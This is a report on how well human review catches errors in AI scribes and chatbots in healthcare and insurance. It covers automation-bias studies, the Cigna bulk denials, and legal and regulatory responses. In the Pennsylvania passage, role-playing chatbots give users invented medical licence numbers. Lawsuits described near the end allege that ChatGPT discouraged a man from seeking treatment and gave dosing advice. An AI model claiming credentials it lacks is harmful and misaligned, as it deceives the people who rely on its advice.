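The argument for relying on review has five premises:

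1. A qualified person sees every output before anyone acts on it.
2. That person has the source at hand or remembers the visit.
3. They have time to compare the output with it.
4. They notice the errors.
5. They correct the errors they notice.

If all five steps work, no error gets through. But each step depends on the ones before it, so small failure rates compound. If each step works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, review removes only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the errors.

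### A review and a signature

A review can catch an error only if the reviewer would respond differently to a false output than to a true one. A doctor's signature on a note shows who takes responsibility for it, but it isn't evidence that the note is true if the doctor signs every note without reading it.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, which was not a language model, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and sent the mismatches to the doctors. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

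Cigna called this description incorrect. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screening, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment.

One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Adding a second reviewer was therefore not enough to correct the error. A language model could make bulk approval of denials harder to recognise, because each denial would come with a plausible written reason.

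### Who sees the output, and with what source

Human review assumes that an expert reads the output before anyone acts on it. That assumption is false for most chatbots, because patients and customers act on the answers directly. It is more realistic for AI scribes, whose notes need a clinician's signature.

A doctor signing a scribe's note usually has no transcript open and relies on memory, which fades. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed their scribe's drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. For a quarter of the drafts, the gap was more than 21 hours, by which time a doctor may have seen twenty other patients.

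Claims adjusters have the claim file but didn't witness the accident or the treatment, so they can't check an AI-generated summary against memory. To check it properly, they would have to read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### Time to compare

Time spent checking reduces the time a tool saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft has advertised an average saving of five minutes per visit for its scribe. The same paper cites a study of 332 physicians using a different scribe, Abridge, in which the average time per note fell by 57 seconds, from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes. Abridge wrote 15% of the notes by the end of the study, so the average is only a rough guide to the time doctors spend on an AI draft.

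Even so, 4.2 minutes is short for a full comparison. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences. At ten seconds per sentence, checking a note of that length against the conversation would take nearly five minutes. *For the record*, a review of documentation tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives a similar figure, 4.5 minutes, for editing a draft.

Errors also take up doctors' time. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that compared two scribes with usual care, 238 physicians reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* suggests that checking for these may have taken up much of the time the scribes saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the same problem with replies to patients' messages, where errors and unnecessary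 details give doctors more to edit. A hospital that uses the time saved to book more appointments leaves doctors without the time they need for review.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, planted errors in some of them, and let the doctors edit each draft before sending it. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, epocrates reports. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use.

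Doctors did better in a test at a hospital in Seoul. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians edit AI drafts of discharge notes for 50 past cases. The researchers found one hallucination in the drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. But all six had written notes on the same cases by hand in a session that ended only an hour earlier, so they probably knew the cases better than a busy doctor would. One hallucination is also too few to estimate how often doctors catch them.

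One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

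The averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other doctors rather than because wrong advice misled these ones.

Two studies that included a baseline suggest that wrong AI advice misleads people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals made less accurate diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar drop in the accuracy of clinicians' treatment decisions when they saw inaccurate AI predictions.

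Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The system was simulated, and no language model was involved. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

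These figures come from diagnosing cases, not proofreading notes, so they don't measure what share of scribe errors doctors miss. But scribes build trust in a similar way, because most of their drafts contain no serious error. In the scribe pilot, physicians found errors that risked serious harm in 19 of 356 drafts. One draft falsely recorded that a patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Medical Economics (2026) argues that such a low rate is itself dangerous because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

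A more accurate tool may therefore improve signed notes less than expected. The share of signed notes with a serious error is e × m, where e is the share of drafts with a serious error and m is the share of those errors that reviewers miss. As an invented example, suppose a new version halves e from 4% to 2%, but reviewers check less carefully and m rises from 30% to 60%. The share of signed notes with a serious error stays at 1.2%.

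### What doctors' edits reveal

Hospitals sometimes treat edits as evidence of review because software can easily count them. In the scribe pilot, the supplier had edit data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians may have read the notes they left unedited. They found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so they could have left far more than 14.9% unedited without missing a problem. They evidently made many edits for reasons other than accuracy.

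Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied such changes on a larger scale in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. They compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the versions that 241 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, finalised between December 2023 and April 2025. Everyday health terms became 28% less frequent and clinical terms 29%, mainly because clinicians shortened the drafts. Some clinicians replaced "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" or "sugar" with "glucose".

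Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 edited moderately, 28 edited heavily, and four left every section unchanged by the study's measure. The heavy editors probably restructured whole drafts. The researchers counted words but did not count corrected errors, so even the heavy editors may have missed a wrong dose.

In the message experiment, doctors missed errors in about 67% of the erroneous drafts but sent only 35–45% unedited. So in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in or didn't fully correct it.

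### The case for review

The doctor who conducted the visit can catch errors that no software can. Even if the transcript in the migraine case was wrong, the doctor may remember that topiramate left the patient confused. Review before signing may be the last good chance to correct the note.

Review can also work well on errors that people recognise. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Hallucinations may be harder to catch because they usually read like the rest of the note, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely.

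Since doctors' own notes contain errors too, the fair comparison is between a reviewed AI draft and a note that the same doctor writes unaided. Song and colleagues made this comparison. Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written:

| Quality | Written by hand | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
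| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes on every quality, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, though part of the time saved was probably due to familiarity with the cases. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly lowered their average scores for correctness and completeness, even though it usually removed the invented splint. The raters saw the same 50 drafts repeatedly, and when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the differences in correctness were no longer significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence for giving doctors a draft than for the claim that doctors make it more accurate.

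Other evidence suggests that people write better notes than AI scribes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI scribes' notes were less thorough, organised and useful. Fox and colleagues describe the study as a comparison of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, with 30 raters who didn't know which notes were which. If an AI scribe's drafts are worse than a doctor's own notes, reviewers have to correct those shortcomings before the scribe can improve the record.

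### Designing review to catch errors

A reviewer with four minutes should spend them where serious errors are most likely. Fox and colleagues used their audit of three scribes to suggest five questions for a doctor about to sign a note:

- Do the allergies, medicines and doses match what the patient and doctor said?
- Could the examination in the note have taken place?
- Did anyone establish the patient's name and sex, if the record doesn't supply them?
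- Does the note include the diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient?
- Does the note record a planned test or prescription as already done?

The last question covers errors such as listing two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. Fox and colleagues graded as critical 44 of the 46 findings in the two main groups of these errors. They didn't test whether doctors who use the list catch more errors. Software could highlight these parts of the note, although readers might then pay less attention to the rest.

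Links from each passage to its source may not shorten the review, although they should make checking faster. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) tested a display that put charts of patient data beside the AI-written text they supported. Three physicians reviewed 24 cases and reported that the display helped them find information. They noticed no significant time saving, because they were responsible for the whole report and still had to check all of it. A hospital could reasonably adopt links to make review more accurate, but not to save much time.

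Warnings about particular answers have better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. The scores came from three models from different families.

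The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be small, and the trial can't show which cue produced it. Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that showing the reasons for an AI recommendation sometimes increases trust in wrong ones.

Another option is to hide doubtful output. *Selective Prediction* tested this with 259 clinicians, showing inaccurate predictions to 125 and withholding them from the other 134. Withholding the predictions restored part of the accuracy lost to them, but it also made clinicians more likely to leave patients untreated when they needed treatment. This happened only among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A tool that withholds a statement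 should therefore show that it has done so.

Some tools make the doctor tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed the note, though Ontario did not require this of the scribes it approved. The tick makes clear who is responsible, but a doctor can tick a box as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials. A better version would require the doctor to check something, such as by entering the dose of a new drug from memory before the draft's dose appears.

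Hospitals can measure how well review works by auditing a random sample of visits. Auditors compare each AI draft with the recording, list the serious errors, and then look for them in the signed note:

catch rate = 1 − (errors left in signed notes / errors in drafts)

For example, at the rate in the scribe pilot, 400 visits might yield 21 drafts with one serious error each. If seven of those errors remain in the signed notes, the catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 83%. The hospital has to keep the drafts and recordings, and auditors should also look for errors doctors introduced while editing.

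Software can do some of the searching. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls to audit 565 notes, but their method sends full transcripts to two companies, so a hospital would need data agreements first. Getting busy doctors to assess their own notes is harder. In the scribe pilot, the assessment form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, yet the volunteers completed a median of 11 of the 20 assessments requested, despite regular reminders.

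The experiments described here all tested clinicians. Adjusters may be better at spotting contradictions, since looking for them is part of the job, or worse, since they have no memory of the events. An insurer could find out by planting known errors in some claim summaries, counting how many its adjusters catch, and correcting the rest before anyone decides the claims. It could also use review times to identify decisions made too fast for anyone to have read the file. Cigna tracked similar data, sending its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how quickly they cleared cases.

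## Legal responsibility for false output

If the false line about topiramate cost the migraine patient money or damaged her health, three parties might have to compensate her: the company that developed the tool, the hospital or insurer that used it, and the doctor who signed the note. More than one can be liable for the same error, and who pays depends on the country, the contracts between them and how careful each was.

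The law also regulates these tools before anything goes wrong. Some rules concern accuracy, while others require only a process, such as review by a clinician. An organisation can follow such a process correctly and still act on a false statement.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt.

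Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a family death. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that the airline accepts no applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

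The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. **A duty of care.** Air Canada owed one because Moffatt was its customer.
2. **An untrue or misleading statement.** The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot.
3. **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less accurate than another.
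5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website, so the company is responsible for the chatbot's answers as it is for the site's pages.

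The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. It didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. It also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

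The decision bears directly on the accuracy of chatbot answers, but it requires companies to take reasonable care, not to be perfect. A company that had thoroughly tested its chatbot and corrected known errors could argue that it was not negligent if the chatbot still gave a false answer.

### An insurer's chatbot

Courts don't have to follow *Moffatt*. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. In a mailing list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, but expected many similar cases.

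The tribunal never established what kind of chatbot Air Canada used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably wasn't built on a large language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the software produced its answer, so it applies equally to an insurer's chatbot that invents an exclusion.

An insurer would have a better defence under the contract, because it could produce the policy, and a chatbot's answer doesn't normally change what a policy covers. But customers could bring a separate claim for misrepresentation, which compensates them for what they lost by believing the answer.

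That loss depends on what the customer would have done without the false answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells her that her policy covers physiotherapy, and she spends $900 on treatment she would not otherwise have booked, her loss is $900. If it wrongly tells her that the policy covers a burst pipe, she may lose very little, because she would have had to repair the pipe anyway.

A false "no" from a chatbot does not itself reduce what the insurer owes. The customer with the written-off car is still entitled to the full price under her policy, even though the chatbot's answer left out her endorsement. She doesn't need to prove negligence, but she has to discover the mistake before a deadline passes or she signs a settlement for the lower amount.

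An insurer might warn customers to check the policy. Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot linked to the correct page, but a clear warning beside each answer could make it less reasonable for customers to rely on the answer alone. This argument is weaker if the insurer advertises the chatbot as a way to avoid reading the policy.

### Claims against developers

A developer that supplies a general chatbot has a different relationship with the person harmed. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The accusation was a hallucination. The journalist checked it, didn't believe it and didn't publish it.

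Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, would not have taken the statement as fact, and that Walters had not shown negligence or any damage. The ruling gives developers some protection when they warn users, but nobody in the case relied on the false statement. A patient who takes a wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it would have a stronger case on reliance.

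Another 2025 decision was less favourable to developers. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenage user's death to proceed against Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI. Product liability can make a company responsible for a defective product even if the customer can't prove carelessness. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't establish whether a chatbot's output can be a defect.

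Two lawsuits filed in 2026 concern medical advice from ChatGPT. In one, Scott Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

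CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a second suit, by David Rosenthal of Washington state. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. The allegations are unproven, and both men would have to show that the advice contributed to what happened to them.

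Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. That claim is about who may give medical advice, so its success does not depend on whether the advice was accurate.

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in 2026, and its case relies partly on a chatbot giving a false medical licence number, according to *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026). Reporters from Spotlight PA, a news organisation, got false numbers from chatbots on five other role-playing sites. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. An invented licence number is easier to prove false than most medical advice, because the state can check it against its own register.

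### Advertised hallucination rates

Vendors can also be liable for what they say about their products. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises charts and drafts clinical notes for hospitals. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were probably misleading under the state's consumer protection law. The company settled in September 2024 but denied breaking the law.

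Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) sets out the terms. If Pieces advertises a figure for the accuracy of its AI products, it must disclose:

- what the figure means, including how the company defines it
- the method or procedure that the company used to calculate it.

Pieces also may not make false or misleading statements about its products, and must tell customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses. It paid no penalty.

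The settlement regulates only claims about accuracy, so Pieces could comply by honestly publishing a poor rate or by publishing none. It binds only Pieces, but buyers of other companies' tools can ask for the same information, since a hallucination rate means little without its definition. They should also ask how many outputs the vendor checked. To support a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a vendor would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no hallucinations of the kind the rate counts.

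### When a healthcare tool is a medical device

If the law treats a tool as a medical device, its maker may have to provide evidence of safety before selling it and report serious incidents afterwards. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools for health professionals fall outside the definition. Its current version, issued on 29 January, replaced one from three weeks earlier. A tool is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

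1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of making it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that vendors describe how they validated the software and the results, but sets no maximum error rate. It also recommends that the output show missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because doctors lack the time to review its reasoning, and FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure.

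Reviewing the basis for a recommendation doesn't always expose a hallucination. If a tool invents a test result and then recommends a drug because of it, the recommendation follows from the stated reason, so the doctor has to check the chart for the result.

FDA's guidance, which is not binding, includes an exception to the agency's usual reading of the third criterion. If a tool gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, and the tool meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

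The regulator in Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers AI scribes and related tools in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The table compares the two approaches.

| What the tool does | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a visit for a clinician to review | Not a device if it meets the four criteria | Not a device |
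| Suggests possible diagnoses to a clinician | Not a device if it meets the four criteria | Device |
| Recommends treatment directly to a patient | Device, though FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some software | Device, if its maker intends it to guide treatment |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Device, because it replaces the clinician's judgment | Device |

A chatbot that explains an insurance policy would normally fall outside both sets of rules, since its purpose is not to diagnose or treat anyone.

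### AI scribes in England

Since 29 July 2026, Britain's MHRA has not treated an AI scribe as a medical device if a clinician reviews its output and it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests billing and diagnosis codes for conditions named in the conversation. Under earlier guidance, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, a scribe counted as a device if it produced summaries for a patient's record.

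A month later, Stanciuc reported that 27 AI scribes were in use in England's health service and that none was regulated as a medical device. The new guidance had removed most ordinary scribes from device regulation, so the report doesn't show that suppliers were breaking the rules. A product that suggested diagnoses would still need to comply with device regulation.

The registration status of individual suppliers' products is less clear. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* says that suppliers generally need device registration to join NHS England's list of scribe suppliers, but NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires it only "as applicable". Some suppliers may have registered under the earlier rules, so a hospital should check the status of the product it uses. A listing doesn't prove that a product is accurate, because suppliers certify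 themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

The MHRA judges whether an AI scribe is a medical device by its maker's intended purpose. It says that unintended output does not by itself create a new purpose, so a scribe does not become a device just because it hallucinates a diagnosis. The MHRA still expects makers to reduce known risks such as hallucination through design, and regards warnings as the weakest protection. A scribe designed to add diagnoses that the doctor had not mentioned would probably be a device.

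Marketing can also change whether a scribe counts as a device. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes do the same thing, but only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that this regulates similar products differently according to their marketing. The college also argues that a summary supports decisions in practice if doctors use it to choose a treatment.

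The industry group techUK defends the change in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, which describes most scribes as administrative tools and the earlier approach as cautious and temporary. The college has the better argument about risk, because a wrong drug in a summary can harm a patient whatever the maker intended. But treating every scribe as a medical device would not guarantee accurate notes, and British law doesn't require certification by an outside body for the lowest-risk class of device.

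The rules may change again. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, England's health safety investigator announced an investigation in August 2026. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) made recommendations for a new framework in September. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the government accepted all 44 recommendations.

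### The doctor, the hospital and the supplier

Healthwatch collected a case in which a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told the opposite.

The doctor who approves such a note is responsible for checking it. Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent* quotes the same advice from the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing legal claims. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, also makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for care.

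A hospital trust or general practice may have to pay a claim over false output instead of the doctor. NHS England warns that this can happen if nobody can establish which other party is liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance. The trust or practice controls the patient's treatment and can't pass its duty of care to a software company. It can still sue the supplier, and their contract largely determines how much it can recover. NHS England describes this area of law as "largely uncharted", with few court decisions to go by.

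The patient may therefore not need to prove whether the speech recognition or the language model dropped the word. The trust does need to know which one did if it wants to recover money from the supplier, so it has good reason to keep recordings and drafts. NHS England also advises trusts to negotiate the right to monitor performance throughout the contract, including when the supplier updates its model.

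All scribes used in the NHS, including those that are not medical devices, must also meet clinical safety standards. The supplier and the organisation using the scribe must document its hazards and how they control them. The standards regulate this process but do not set a maximum hallucination rate.

### Rules for insurers

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits a health insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on group data.

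These rules mostly govern process. The law also requires insurers to review each tool's performance periodically and revise it to maximise accuracy and reliability, but sets no minimum standard. The insurer in the migraine case could comply fully and still refuse the injection.

If an insurance contract promises a person's involvement, that involvement must also be genuine. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over Cigna's bulk denials to proceed. The plan members who sued argue that their plan promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing denials in batches broke that promise. As with the contract claims against UnitedHealth described earlier, the judge did not decide whether the insurer broke its contract.

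In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have since issued to their insurers. It says that existing law already applies to decisions insurers make with AI, and that these decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory. Most of the bulletin is about process rather than accuracy, and covers a written programme for governing AI, testing it and overseeing suppliers.

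The follow-up in 2026 is a trial of the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions state regulators can ask insurers. The questions cover how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, which carry the most risk and what data they use. Regulators can learn from the answers whether an insurer tests for false output, but the tool doesn't measure the errors.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if an insurer uses it to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The developer must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. Insurers must arrange human oversight and, before first using the system, assess its effect on people's rights. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

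An underwriting assistant that summarises medical reports for a life insurer could fall into this category, although the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work. A tool that reads claims files would normally fall outside the category because it doesn't assess risk or price cover. A policy chatbot would normally fall outside it for the same reason, though the Act requires companies to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI.

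EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance covers many of the uses that the EU AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, including claims handling. In it, EIOPA advises national supervisors on how to apply existing insurance law, without creating new duties. EIOPA expects accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight in proportion to the risk, and holds insurers responsible for the AI systems they use, including those bought from other companies. The opinion sets no maximum error rate, so each insurer has to decide what rate of false chatbot answers is acceptable and be able to justify it to its supervisor.
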